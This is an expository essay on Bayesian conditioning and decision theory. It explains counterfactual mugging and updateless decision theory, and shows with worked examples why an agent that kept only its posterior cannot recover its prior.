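# Why a prior cannot be recovered by inverting Bayesian conditioning

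## Conditioning, policies and counterfactual mugging

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule in statistics and formal epistemology for revising beliefs given evidence. An agent that follows it assigns a probability to each way things might be. When evidence arrives, the agent sets the probability of every excluded possibility to zero and scales up the others until they again sum to one. Many different sets of starting probabilities lead to the same final set, so someone who has only the final set can't work out which starting set produced it. This loss is harmless for most purposes, because the excluded possibilities no longer affect what anyone should do. But decision theorists have described choices in which, on some views, the right act depends on the probabilities that the excluded possibilities had before conditioning.

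A *world* is one complete way things might be, detailed enough to settle every question at issue. An agent's *prior* is the probabilities it gives to worlds before learning a given piece of evidence. *Evidence* is what the agent then learns, and for calculation we can treat a piece of evidence E as the set of worlds compatible with it. The weight of the evidence, P(E), is the total prior probability of those worlds. *Conditioning* on E gives each world w in E the new probability P(w) / P(E) and every world outside E zero. The resulting probabilities are the *posterior*.

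Suppose a woman knows that a letter is in one of four drawers, and thinks it is more likely to be in the upper drawers than the lower ones. She opens the top two and finds them empty. The remaining two drawers had prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so she divides each by their sum, 0.3.

| The letter is in | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Drawer 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drawer 3 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
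| Drawer 4 | 0.1 | 1/3 |

Drawers 1 and 2 are now ruled-out worlds, and the 0.4 and 0.3 she used to give them are the erased weights. If she had started with 0.1 for drawer 1 and 0.6 for drawer 2, she would have ended with the same right-hand column. The erased weights don't affect her search, because she opens drawer 3 next whatever she used to think about drawer 1.

### The coin that landed tails

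The standard example of a choice where the prior might still make a difference is *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in March 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin, which lands tails. Omega explains this to the agent and asks for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

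Nesov sets up the game so that paying costs the agent $100 and brings nothing in return. The agent had never heard of the game before the toss, so it could not bind itself in advance, say by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Omega will not return after this one offer, so paying does not help the agent's reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so the agent cannot count on a copy of itself collecting the money in another branch.

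There are two ways to work out what paying is worth, taking utility to be simply dollars. The first uses the prior, in which heads and tails each have probability 0.5. An agent disposed to pay gets $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails:

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950.

An agent disposed to refuse gets nothing either way, so its expectation is 0. The second calculation uses the posterior. The agent has learned that the coin landed tails, so heads now has probability zero:

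0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −100.

Refusing is still worth $0, so the disposition to pay looks $4,950 better before the toss, and the act of paying looks $100 worse after it. Both calculations are correct. They use the same payoffs and differ only in the probability of heads.

This holds even if Omega is much less reliable. If it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability q, then before the toss payers expect 5,000q − 50 and refusers expect 5,000(1 − q), since Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying has the higher expected value whenever q is above 0.505, barely better than guessing.

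In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they treat as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but without the seemingly magic being that leads some readers to dismiss the problem. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and a separate scoring rule gives Bob an incentive to be honest. Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, the best possible result. But if Alice is someone who shows her low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents each time. Before the deal she would rather be someone who hides, but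 once she sees a low card she would rather show it. The low card corresponds to tails in counterfactual mugging, and Bob needs only a good understanding of Alice.

### Choosing a policy

A *policy* specifies an act for each thing one might learn. Its *ex ante value* is its expected utility under the prior. The figure of 4,950 is the ex ante value of the policy "pay if the coin lands tails and Omega asks". One chooses in an *updateless* way by following the policy with the highest ex ante value, whatever one has learned since.

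Despite its name, an updateless agent does take into account that the coin landed tails. A policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, so the agent needs the observation to know which act to take. But the observation does not affect how the agent ranks policies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the procedure in this order: the agent goes through the possible mappings from observations to actions, selects the best, and only then uses the observation to look up the act.

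It matters that the agent compares whole policies. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with another coin. Someone tosses it, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but the agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. Of the four possible policies, taking $20 on both sides is worth $20, taking $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. An agent that used its prior but weighed one act at a time could still settle for $10 if it expected that it would have taken $10 on the other side. The first version of the theory had this flaw, which its inventor, Wei Dai, fixed by ranking policies instead of single acts.

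In everyday choices, the updateless agent and the ordinary conditioning agent do the same thing. If what an agent does after learning E changes nothing in the worlds outside E, those worlds contribute the same amount to every policy being compared, so the best policy is to condition on E and pick the best act. The woman with the letter is in this position. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does on tails determines what it receives on heads, so the heads world contributes different amounts to different policies.

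### Who pays and who refuses

The two best-known decision theories both recommend refusing to pay. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how well things can be expected to go given that one performs them. In their usual forms, both use the posterior. Once heads has probability zero, paying has no expected benefit under either theory to offset the $100 loss.

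Yet both evidential and causal agents would have wanted to commit to paying in advance. According to LessWrong, an evidential agent would commit at any time before seeing the coin. A causal agent would commit only before Omega examined it to make the prediction, because a later commitment could not affect that prediction. Refusing is therefore uncomfortable even for people who think it correct. They agree that paying was the better policy to have, and they have learned nothing that the calculation did not already allow for.

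Dai presented what became known as updateless decision theory in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with counterfactual mugging as its first worked example. He writes the game as a short computer program with a heads branch and a tails branch, weights each branch at one half, and has the agent pick the output with the best weighted total, which is to pay. The agent never sets a branch's weight to zero. It may leave out a branch that its choice can't affect, but only to save work.

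Much the same rule appeared in academic philosophy, in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Meacham starts from puzzles in which agents would do better if they could irrevocably bind themselves to a plan. He defines a "cohesive" decision theory, which picks the acts an agent would have bound itself to, as judged by its initial probabilities. His draft dates from May 2009, two months after Nesov's post. David Gauthier had argued earlier for choosing among whole plans of action. Meacham presents his rule as having real attractions and some odd consequences, and he leaves open whether standard decision theory is still the better choice overall.

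Meacham also considers the obvious objection that an agent ought to act on what it believes now, not on what it used to believe. He replies that this is circular, because it judges the cohesive agent unreasonable by defining "reasonable" as maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, and that definition is what is in dispute. His reply seems right, but it only removes an objection to paying and doesn't give the agent a reason to pay.

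Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that selects policies does at least as well everywhere as one that conditions first, and better wherever the two diverge. Their reason is that "condition, then choose" is itself a policy, so the policy-selecting agent can always imitate the conditioning one, but not the reverse. Whether it does better depends on the measure. Payers do better by $4,950 on average under the prior, but in the world where the coin landed tails, which is the only actual one, the refuser ends up $100 richer. Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up the money counts as "winning", without answering. According to LessWrong's entry on the case, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, argues that most people agree to pay once they imagine Omega as a regular feature of the world that often makes such offers. But repeated offers give even a causal decision theorist a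 motive to pay, since paying today may earn $10,000 tomorrow, so that answer doesn't carry over to the single encounter. Whether the probability of heads should count after the coin has landed is a separate question from whether the agent can still find out what that probability was.

A causal decision theorist working from current beliefs could still have a reason to pay. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, then an agent that seems to see tails might be the simulation, which Omega is running because the real coin landed heads. If the agent gives that possibility a probability of one half, and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money, paying is again worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove that for a broad class of prediction problems, suitable beliefs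 about which copy one might be make the ex ante best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist. They also show that this can fail where the prediction jumps abruptly with small changes in the agent's policy. Such an agent has not conditioned on tails, so it still gives heads a probability of one half and has lost none of its prior.

### An agent that kept only its posterior

Every updateless rule described so far takes the prior as an input, so it assumes that the agent has kept its prior. Dai's agent permanently keeps its branch weights. Meacham's main formula contains the agent's initial probabilities. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines its theory by a formula that takes the agent's probability distribution P and its observation x as separate inputs. Where a causal agent would condition P on x, an agent following this theory leaves P unchanged and considers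 what would follow if its decision procedure, given x, returned each possible output.

Now take an agent that conditioned on tails in the ordinary way, overwrote its prior with the result and kept no record. It later accepts the case for updateless choice and wants to follow the policy that was best by its prior. To evaluate paying, it needs one missing number, the prior probability of heads. If that number was 0.5, paying has an ex ante value of $4,950. If the coin was heavily biased and the number was 0.001, the value is 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100, a loss of $89.90, and the agent should refuse. Conditioning on tails turns both priors into the same posterior.

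In Nesov's version, Omega says the coin is fair. An agent that remembers this still knows the coin's chance, though whether a known chance can replace a lost prior is a separate question. Knowing the coin is fair also doesn't tell the agent the other prior probabilities that affect which policy is best. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega was above roughly one third (4,950 / 14,950), refusing was the better policy, even with a fair coin. An agent facing Omega has already ruled out No-mega, so it has lost that prior probability too.

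Some of the literature comes close to this situation. Meacham mentions a variant of his rule in which the agent needs only its present beliefs about what its initial probabilities might have been. The agent computes the value of each strategy under every candidate prior and averages the results, weighting each candidate by how likely it now seems. The agent still needs a way to set these weights. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that discover a possibility they had never conceived of, and have them construct the prior they should have had at the outset. They take the principles for setting such a prior as given.

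The agent that kept no record of its prior has only its posterior, which assigns probability one to tails and zero to heads. If it uses these probabilities to evaluate the policy of paying, the expected value is −$100, so it refuses, just as it would if it evaluated only the act of paying.

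## What conditioning erases and what it keeps

An agent left with only its posterior can still work out which priors it might have started from. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, the agent has learned E, and its posterior is Q. A prior P is a candidate if it gives E some positive probability and conditioning it on E yields Q. The candidates are exactly the mixtures

P = tQ + (1 − t)R,

where t is any number above 0 and at most 1, and R is any probability distribution over the worlds outside E. To form a mixture, multiply the probabilities in Q by t and those in R by 1 − t, then add the two world by world. (If E contains every world, the agent has ruled nothing out, so t is 1 and P is simply Q.)

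The proof has to show that every such mixture is a candidate and that there are no other candidates. For the first part, Q puts all its probability on worlds in E and R puts all of its probability elsewhere, so the mixture gives E probability t, which is not zero. A world w in E has probability tQ(w) in the mixture. Conditioning on E divides this by t, which gives Q(w), and sets the probability of each world outside E to zero, whatever R gave it. So the mixture conditions to Q.

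Let P be any prior that gives Q when conditioned on E, and let t = P(E). For each world w in E, P(w)/t = Q(w), so P(w) = tQ(w). If t is 1, the worlds outside E have probability 0, and P equals Q. If t is less than 1, the worlds outside E share the remaining 1 − t. Dividing their probabilities by 1 − t gives a distribution R over those worlds, so P is the mixture tQ + (1 − t)R.

Anything that narrows the candidates down further has to come from somewhere other than Q.

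### The weight of the evidence and the split among ruled-out worlds

The formula has two unknowns, t and R. The number t is P(E), or how strongly the agent expected E to be true. R is what the agent would have believed if it had learned that E was false. An agent can lose either one without losing the other.

The woman with the letter gave her four drawers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This time she opens drawers 3 and 4 and finds them empty. Her probabilities for the other two total 0.7, so her posterior is 4/7 for drawer 1 and 3/7 for drawer 2. A second woman started with 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.80 because she was fairly sure the letter was in drawer 4. She also opens drawers 3 and 4 and finds them empty. Her probabilities for the other two total 0.14, and 0.08/0.14 and 0.06/0.14 are also 4/7 and 3/7. The empty drawers surprised only the second woman, but both women now assign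 the same probabilities to the letter's location.

The two women differ in both unknowns. For the first, t is 0.7 and R gives 2/3 to drawer 3 and 1/3 to drawer 4. For the second, t is 0.14 and R gives 3/43 to drawer 3 and 40/43 to drawer 4. Pairing each woman's t with the other's R gives two more priors, and all four priors lead to the same posterior.

| t | R (drawer 3, drawer 4) | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 | Drawer 4 |
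| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.14 | 3/43, 40/43 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 3/43, 40/43 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.279 |
| 0.14 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.573 | 0.287 |

A prior over n worlds contains n − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must sum to one. If k worlds survive, the posterior contains k − 1 free numbers, so conditioning erases n − k. One of the erased numbers is t, and the other n − k − 1 specify R. Each woman has lost two numbers. An agent that considers only heads and tails, and sees tails, has lost just one, because R must give the single ruled-out world probability one. With a thousand worlds and ten survivors, the agent has lost 990 numbers, 989 of which describe the split among the ruled-out worlds.

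### What survives

Conditioning multiplies every surviving world's probability by the same factor, 1/t, so the ratios between surviving worlds don't change. In every row of the table, drawer 1 is four-thirds as likely as drawer 2 both before and after conditioning. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, includes this feature in his informal statement of the rule. David Lewis used the feature to argue that conditioning is the smallest change that makes the evidence certain.

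Conditioning also preserves some conditional probabilities. If F can be true only if E is, and Q gives F a positive probability, then the probability of anything given F is the same under Q as under the prior. The posterior probability of each surviving world is also an upper bound on its prior probability. The prior probability is tQ(w), and t is at most 1, so neither woman can have given drawer 1 a prior probability above 4/7.

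There is no useful limit of this kind on the priors of propositions that are true in some surviving worlds and some ruled-out ones. "The letter is in drawer 1 or drawer 3" now has probability 4/7, but its prior could have been any number strictly between zero and one, depending on t and R. Skyrms writes in *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* that an agent that learns S loses information about the initial relative probabilities of statements that do not entail S. Such statements include propositions the agent now rejects and many that it still takes seriously.

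Conditioning on E and then on F gives the same posterior as conditioning once on "E and F", provided "E and F" had positive probability, so E in the theorem can stand for everything the agent has learned. Even if the agent could undo the last step, it would recover only its previous posterior, which still assigns zero to everything the earlier steps ruled out.

### Giving up a belief

Skyrms mentions an agent that conditions on S, decides this was an error and wants to "deconditionalize". Belief revision researchers call this contraction, which means giving up a proposition that one had accepted with probability one. Peter Gärdenfors proposed axioms for it in the 1980s. The most important one requires conditioning to reverse contraction, so that an agent that gives up E and then learns E again returns to the probabilities it had before giving up E.

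Gärdenfors proved that the contracted state is then always a mixture of the agent's current beliefs and some distribution over the worlds it had ruled out, which is the same form as the candidates for a lost prior. Olsson's *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?* (1995) points out that this leaves open how much probability the abandoned belief should keep (t) and how to share out the rest (R). *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2015) still called the proportions of the mixture an "open issue" that the literature had largely ignored. *Probabilistic Belief Contraction* attributes the neglect of the whole topic to the difficulty of finding a reasonable way to reverse conditioning.

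In one of Olsson's examples, an agent assigns five worlds the probabilities (1/4, 3/4, 0, 0, 0), then gives up the belief that one of the first three is actual. It may move to (1/8, 3/8, 0, 0, 1/2), (1/8, 3/8, 0, 1/2, 0), (1/16, 3/16, 0, 1/2, 1/4) or infinitely many other distributions. All of them keep the 1 to 3 ratio between the first two worlds and the zero for the third. The third world is compatible with the abandoned belief, so conditioning on that belief would only have rescaled its probability, and the zero must have been there already. An agent that forgets what its evidence was can't tell whether a zero was there before the evidence or was produced by it.

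Olsson thinks the axioms are too weak, because they allow an agent to become more certain by giving up a belief. For example, an agent with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) can give up the belief that one of the first two worlds is actual and move to (1/16, 1/16, 14/16). Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, then falls from 1 bit to about 0.67. Olsson therefore adds an axiom that giving up a belief must increase entropy.

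Olsson's axiom is reasonable for deciding what to believe next, but it is a bad guide to what an agent used to believe. An agent can start out at (1/16, 1/16, 14/16), nearly sure of the third world, and then learn that the third world is not actual. Conditioning takes it to (1/2, 1/2, 0), which leaves it less certain than before. If it later used Olsson's axiom to look for its old prior, it would reject the correct one. Contraction theorists can settle t and R by choosing a sensible policy, but an agent looking for its own prior is trying to recover a fact about its past.

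### Evidence that makes worlds unlikely without ruling them out

All this holds only if the evidence rules worlds out completely. Often it only makes some of them less likely, and then the update can be reversed. The likelihood of a world is the probability of the evidence if that world is actual. To update, the agent multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood and rescales. To reverse the update, the agent divides each posterior probability by the likelihood and rescales, as described in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021). This works if the agent knows every likelihood and none of them is zero.

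Suppose the first woman only glances into drawers 3 and 4 in poor light and sees no letter. If the letter were in one of them, she would have a 0.1 chance of missing it. If it is in drawer 1 or 2, she is certain to see no letter, so the four likelihoods are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying them by her prior and rescaling gives a posterior of about 0.548, 0.411, 0.027 and 0.014. If she then forgets the prior, she can divide her posterior by the likelihoods to get about 0.548, 0.411, 0.274 and 0.137, which sum to 1.37. Dividing each by 1.37 gives her prior of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

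As the light improves, she is less likely to miss the letter, and recovering her prior becomes more sensitive to error. When she divides a posterior probability by the likelihood, she divides any error in it too, so a likelihood of 0.001 makes the error a thousand times larger before she rescales. The table shows what happens if she knows the likelihoods exactly but remembers her posterior to only four decimal places.

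| Chance of missing the letter | Remembered posterior, drawers 3 and 4 | Recovered prior, drawers 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0274, 0.0137 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0028, 0.0014 | 0.402, 0.301, 0.198, 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 0.408, 0.306, 0.214, 0.071 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000, 0.0000 | 0.571, 0.429, 0, 0 |

In the third row, drawer 3 looks three times as likely as drawer 4, when it was twice as likely. In the last row she has nothing left to recover. She will also get the prior wrong if she is wrong about the likelihood. If the chance of missing the letter is 0.001 and she thinks it is 0.002, she will put the prior probability of the bottom two drawers at 0.18 instead of 0.3, even if she remembers her posterior perfectly. So in practice the prior becomes unrecoverable before the likelihood reaches zero, at a point that depends on how precisely the agent stores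 its beliefs.

Statisticians do this kind of subtraction with real data. Held and colleagues use a pooled analysis of seven clinical trials that tested whether corticosteroids reduce deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. The pooled effect, on a logarithmic scale where negative numbers mean fewer deaths, was −0.42, with a precision (one over the variance) of 83.8. To find the effect in the six trials other than RECOVERY, the largest, they treat the pooled figure as a posterior and subtract RECOVERY's contribution. This leaves an effect of −0.26 with a precision of 36.1. Repeating the calculation with the rounded figures gives about −0.28, because the subtraction multiplies an error in the pooled effect by 83.8/36.1, or roughly 2.3. The method also requires the posterior to be more precise than the data being removed. Otherwise, no prior of the assumed bell-curve shape could have produced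 it.

Held and colleagues trace the reversed use of Bayes' theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. Someone guessing 20 random digits would get them all right by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts, but would be certain to do so with perfect extrasensory perception. Anyone who saw this happen and still thought the person more likely not to have perfect extrasensory perception must have started with odds on it below 1 to 10²⁰. Good wanted to help people discover their priors by asking how they would react to imaginary results. He works back from a hypothetical posterior to the prior it requires, but the arithmetic is the same for an agent that has forgotten its prior.

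"Inverse probability" is an older name for reasoning from observed effects to their unobserved causes, which is different from inverting conditioning. Someone who infers from a run of heads that a coin is probably biased is doing inverse probability, but they use Bayes' theorem in the forward direction, with a prior as one of the inputs.

When a likelihood is exactly zero, the division becomes zero over zero. The woman who has properly searched the bottom two drawers has the same problem if she asks how likely drawer 3 is, given that the letter is in one of those two. Conditional probability is usually defined as a ratio, and here both parts are zero. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, describes two alternatives that theorists developed for such problems. One takes conditional probabilities as basic, so the woman could still hold that drawer 3 has probability 2/3 given that the letter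 is in the bottom two. This would preserve R if she kept the old number, though the axioms don't require her to. The value of t would still be lost, because the probability that the letter is in the top two is now 1.

The other alternative allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If she multiplied the probabilities of the bottom two drawers by the same infinitesimal factor instead of setting them to zero, she would preserve the ratio between them. If she also knew the factor, she could divide it out and recover t as well. But she would not have conditioned in the standard sense, and her new beliefs would still contain a scaled-down copy of the prior.

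### Jeffrey conditioning

Evidence is sometimes too vague to express as a proposition that the agent is now certain of. In *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, Diaconis and Zabell (1983) give the example of someone who hears a recording of Shakespeare on the radio and comes to think that the reader is probably Laurence Olivier and not John Gielgud. The listener is not certain of anything new. Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases divides the worlds into cells, here an Olivier cell and a Gielgud cell, and gives each cell a new probability. Within a cell, each world keeps its old share. If Eᵢ is the cell that contains w, the new probability of w is

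Q(w) = P(w) × Q(Eᵢ) / P(Eᵢ).

Solving this for P(w) gives P(w) = Q(w) × P(Eᵢ) / Q(Eᵢ). The agent knows Q(w) and Q(Eᵢ) from its present beliefs, but it has to get the old cell probabilities P(Eᵢ) from somewhere else. If there are m cells and all of them still have positive probability, the agent is missing m − 1 numbers, however many worlds there are.

Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* contains an example with four worlds, whose prior probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first two form a cell with probability 0.3, and the last two form a cell with probability 0.7. An experience leads the agent to give each cell probability 1/2, so the worlds' new probabilities are 1/6, 1/3, 3/14 and 2/7. From these alone, the agent can tell that the prior probabilities were in the ratio 1 to 2 in the first cell and 3 to 4 in the second, but not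 what the prior probability of each cell was.

The agent could recover its prior if it remembered one more number, the factor by which the experience changed the odds on the first cell. This factor measures what the experience itself contributed. Here the odds went from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3, so dividing the first two probabilities by 7/3 and rescaling all four gives back 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Remembering that the experience left the two cells equally likely would not help, because the agent's present beliefs already show that. Wagner reports that Rudolf Carnap made a related point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s: the new cell probabilities reflect the agent's earlier evidence as well as the new experience.

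Recovering the prior from small probabilities again magnifies errors. Suppose the experience had cut the second cell from 0.7 to 0.0007. The last two worlds would then have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0004, and restoring them would multiply any errors they contained by 1,000. If the experience had cut the cell to zero, the rule would be ordinary conditioning on the first cell, as Diaconis and Zabell note, and the agent would also lose the 3-to-4 ratio between the last two worlds.

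### When the agent does not know what it learned

The mixture theorem assumes that the agent still knows what E was. An agent that has overwritten its prior may have forgotten E too, or may never have been able to express what it learned. Diaconis and Zabell imagine a doctor who has assigned probabilities to the eight possible outcomes of three operations, each a success or a failure. A colleague then mentions that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This is relevant, but it isn't one of the eight outcomes or any combination of them, so the doctor can't condition on it without a richer set of possibilities.

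Diaconis and Zabell (1982) worked out when a change of belief from P to Q could have come from conditioning in some richer set. As *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) restates their result, this is possible if and only if no world's probability grew by more than a fixed factor, meaning that there is a constant c ≥ 1 such that Q(w) ≤ cP(w) for every world w.

If the agent conditioned on some event S in the richer set, the part of a world w in which S occurs has probability P(S) × Q(w). This can't exceed P(w), so the condition holds with c = 1/P(S). Conversely, if the condition holds, each world w can be split into a part with a signal, which has probability Q(w)/c, and a part without one, which has the remaining P(w) − Q(w)/c. This remainder is never negative, by the condition. The signal has a total probability of 1/c, so conditioning on it multiplies each Q(w)/c by c and gives Q.

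With finitely many worlds, the condition requires only that every world with a positive probability now had a positive probability before. This is a much weaker constraint than the mixture theorem gives. The two women share a posterior of 4/7 for drawer 1 and 3/7 for drawer 2. If a woman with this posterior knows that all she learned was that drawers 3 and 4 were empty, her prior for drawer 1 must have been four-thirds of her prior for drawer 2. If she doesn't know what she learned, her prior for the four drawers could have been 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes drawer 2 six times as likely as drawer 1. She would reach the same posterior after a signal that was certain to occur if the letter was in drawer 1, had a one in eight chance of occurring if it was in drawer 2, and could not occur otherwise. The signal's total probability would be 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175, and 0.1/0.175 and 0.075/0.175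 are 4/7 and 3/7. She therefore can't recover even the ratio of her priors for the two drawers, and can conclude only that both were above zero.

With infinitely many worlds, the condition excludes more. For example, suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and world n has prior probability 2/3ⁿ and posterior probability 1/2ⁿ. Both series sum to one and every world has a positive prior. But the ratio of posterior to prior is half of (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit, so conditioning on an event of positive probability could not have produced this change.

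Huttegger extends the result from a single posterior to the whole set of posteriors an agent might have reached. He proves that such a set could have come from a prior by conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of its members, and that the weights are the probabilities of the things the agent might have learned. The mixture theorem has this form with two members. Q is what the agent believes after learning E, R is what it would have believed after learning that E was false, and the weights are t and 1 − t. An agent that also knew its possible posteriors on other, overlapping pieces of evidence could sometimes use them to recover the weights. Huttegger also shows when two different sets of posteriors could share a prior, which matters for agents who disagree.

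He warns that meeting these conditions does not show that anyone learned anything. In one of his examples, an agent will end up with one of two sets of beliefs, and whichever it gets, it will give a probability of 9/10 to having got the other. Such beliefs are plainly defective, but a prior halfway between the two meets the condition, so in a rich enough set of possibilities they could have come from conditioning. *A very short guide to IOI* (2021), a summary of a general framework for statistical inference, raises a similar worry about running Bayes' theorem backwards, which is that someone who did not accept the theorem as the way to reach a distribution may have no reason to accept it as the way to find the prior. An agent whose present beliefs came partly from a blow to the head can still write down every mixture tQ + (1 − t)R, but its old prior may not be among them.

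## How much of the lost information a choice needs

Conditioning can erase hundreds of numbers, and most choices need none of them. The mixture theorem makes it possible to say which choices do. If the prior was tQ + (1 − t)R, the ex ante value V of a policy has two parts:

V = t × (expected utility under Q) + (1 − t) × (expected utility under R).

The first part comes from the worlds that are still possible and the second from the ruled-out worlds. An agent that has kept only Q can calculate the expected utility in the first part, but it doesn't know t or R.

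Suppose the agent has learned E and is choosing between two acts, a and b. It compares a policy that prescribes a on learning E with one that prescribes b and is otherwise the same. In each world, the first policy does better or worse than the second by some amount. Let G be the average of these amounts under Q, and H their average under R. Act a has the higher ex ante value when

tG + (1 − t)H > 0.

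If the choice makes no difference in any ruled-out world, H is zero. Since t is positive, the total then has the same sign as G, which the agent can calculate from its posterior. This is why the woman with the letter could forget what she used to think about the empty drawers. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes the same distinction when it says that choosing by policy and choosing after updating agree in normal problems but can differ when payoffs depend on what the agent would have done on inputs it did not get.

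A predictor makes payoffs depend on that. Even then, the agent needs the lost numbers only if G and H have opposite signs. If a is better on average in both groups of worlds, it is the better choice whatever the value of t.

The payoffs must include everything the policy changes in each world, and decision theorists disagree about what that covers. Cooper and colleagues point out that ex ante expected utility has a causal version and an evidential one. If a predictor works from the agent's genes, adopting a policy is evidence about the prediction but has no effect on it, so only the evidential version counts the prediction's consequences. In counterfactual mugging, the two versions agree as long as the agent could have adopted its policy before Omega examined it.

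Even when G and H conflict, the agent needs much less than its whole prior. Dividing the inequality by t leaves one unknown, H × (1 − t)/t, and the agent only has to know whether G plus this number is above zero. An agent that started with a thousand worlds and kept ten has lost 990 numbers, but a choice between two acts depends on only one weighted sum of them.

### The payment threshold

In counterfactual mugging, paying makes the agent $100 worse off on tails and $10,000 better off on heads. If the prior probability of heads was p, the ex ante value of paying is

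10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100.

This is positive when p is above 1/101 (just under 1 percent), so the agent should pay if its prior odds against heads were shorter than 100 to 1.

An agent that gave heads a probability of 0.02 should therefore pay, because the policy of paying was worth $102 to it on average. An agent that gave heads 0.005 should refuse, because the policy would have cost it $49.50 on average. After the coin lands tails, both have the same posterior, but to choose correctly each needs to know only whether its prior was above or below 1/101, not its exact value. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum post from shortly after Nesov's, asks where the 0.5s in the usual calculation come from and answers that Omega said the coin was fair. The decision doesn't depend on that exact value, since a prior of 0.3 or 0.05 would also have favoured paying.

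The threshold depends on the stakes and on how accurately Omega predicts. If Omega asked for $5,000 instead of $100, the agent should pay only if heads had a prior probability above one third. If Omega asks for $100 and is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, the prior odds on heads must exceed 1/(100(2q − 1)). The probability threshold is 1/101 for a perfect predictor, 1/21 when q is 0.6, and one third when q is 0.51. An agent that remembers only that heads was "unlikely but possible" might therefore know enough to decide when Omega is a perfect predictor, but not when it is a poor one.

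### When the split among ruled-out worlds matters

So far heads has been a single world, so only t was missing. Now suppose heads could have gone two ways. In one heads world the agent meets the usual mugger, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. In the other it meets an "anti-mugger", who takes $10,000 from anyone who would have paid. Call their prior probabilities m and a, and let tails have probability 0.5. The ex ante value of paying is

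10,000m − 10,000a − 50.

Since m and a sum to 0.5, this is positive only if m is above 0.2525. Knowing that the coin was fair is no longer enough, because the agent also has to know something about R, namely that the mugger had more than 50.5 percent of the probability of heads.

The share the mugger needs rises with the prior probability of tails:

| Prior probability of tails (t) | Share of heads the mugger needs |
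| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | just over 50% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 54.5% |
| 0.98 | 74.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% |

Once tails is above 100/101, no split is enough, because heads as a whole has fallen below the payment threshold.

In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, Caspian introduced the "No-mega" mentioned earlier, who rewards refusers instead of fining payers. The comparison is unchanged, since payers still end up $10,000 behind refusers in that world. Caspian also imagined a box, labelled with a number p, that releases No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and asked what one should commit to before opening it. Another commenter calculated that, for a prize ten times the payment, one should commit to paying if p is below 9/29.

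One person who replied to Caspian felt this was cheating, perhaps because counterfactual mugging illustrates a general point about counterfactuals and isn't about which superintelligences one might meet. They admitted to having no formal test for a legitimate problem. A participant in the thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* (UDT is updateless decision theory) went further, arguing that a thought experiment exists to test one feature of a theory, so if an agent's prior happened to favour anti-muggers, we should change the thought experiment. That is reasonable for someone comparing theories on paper, but an agent facing Omega can't stipulate what its own prior was.

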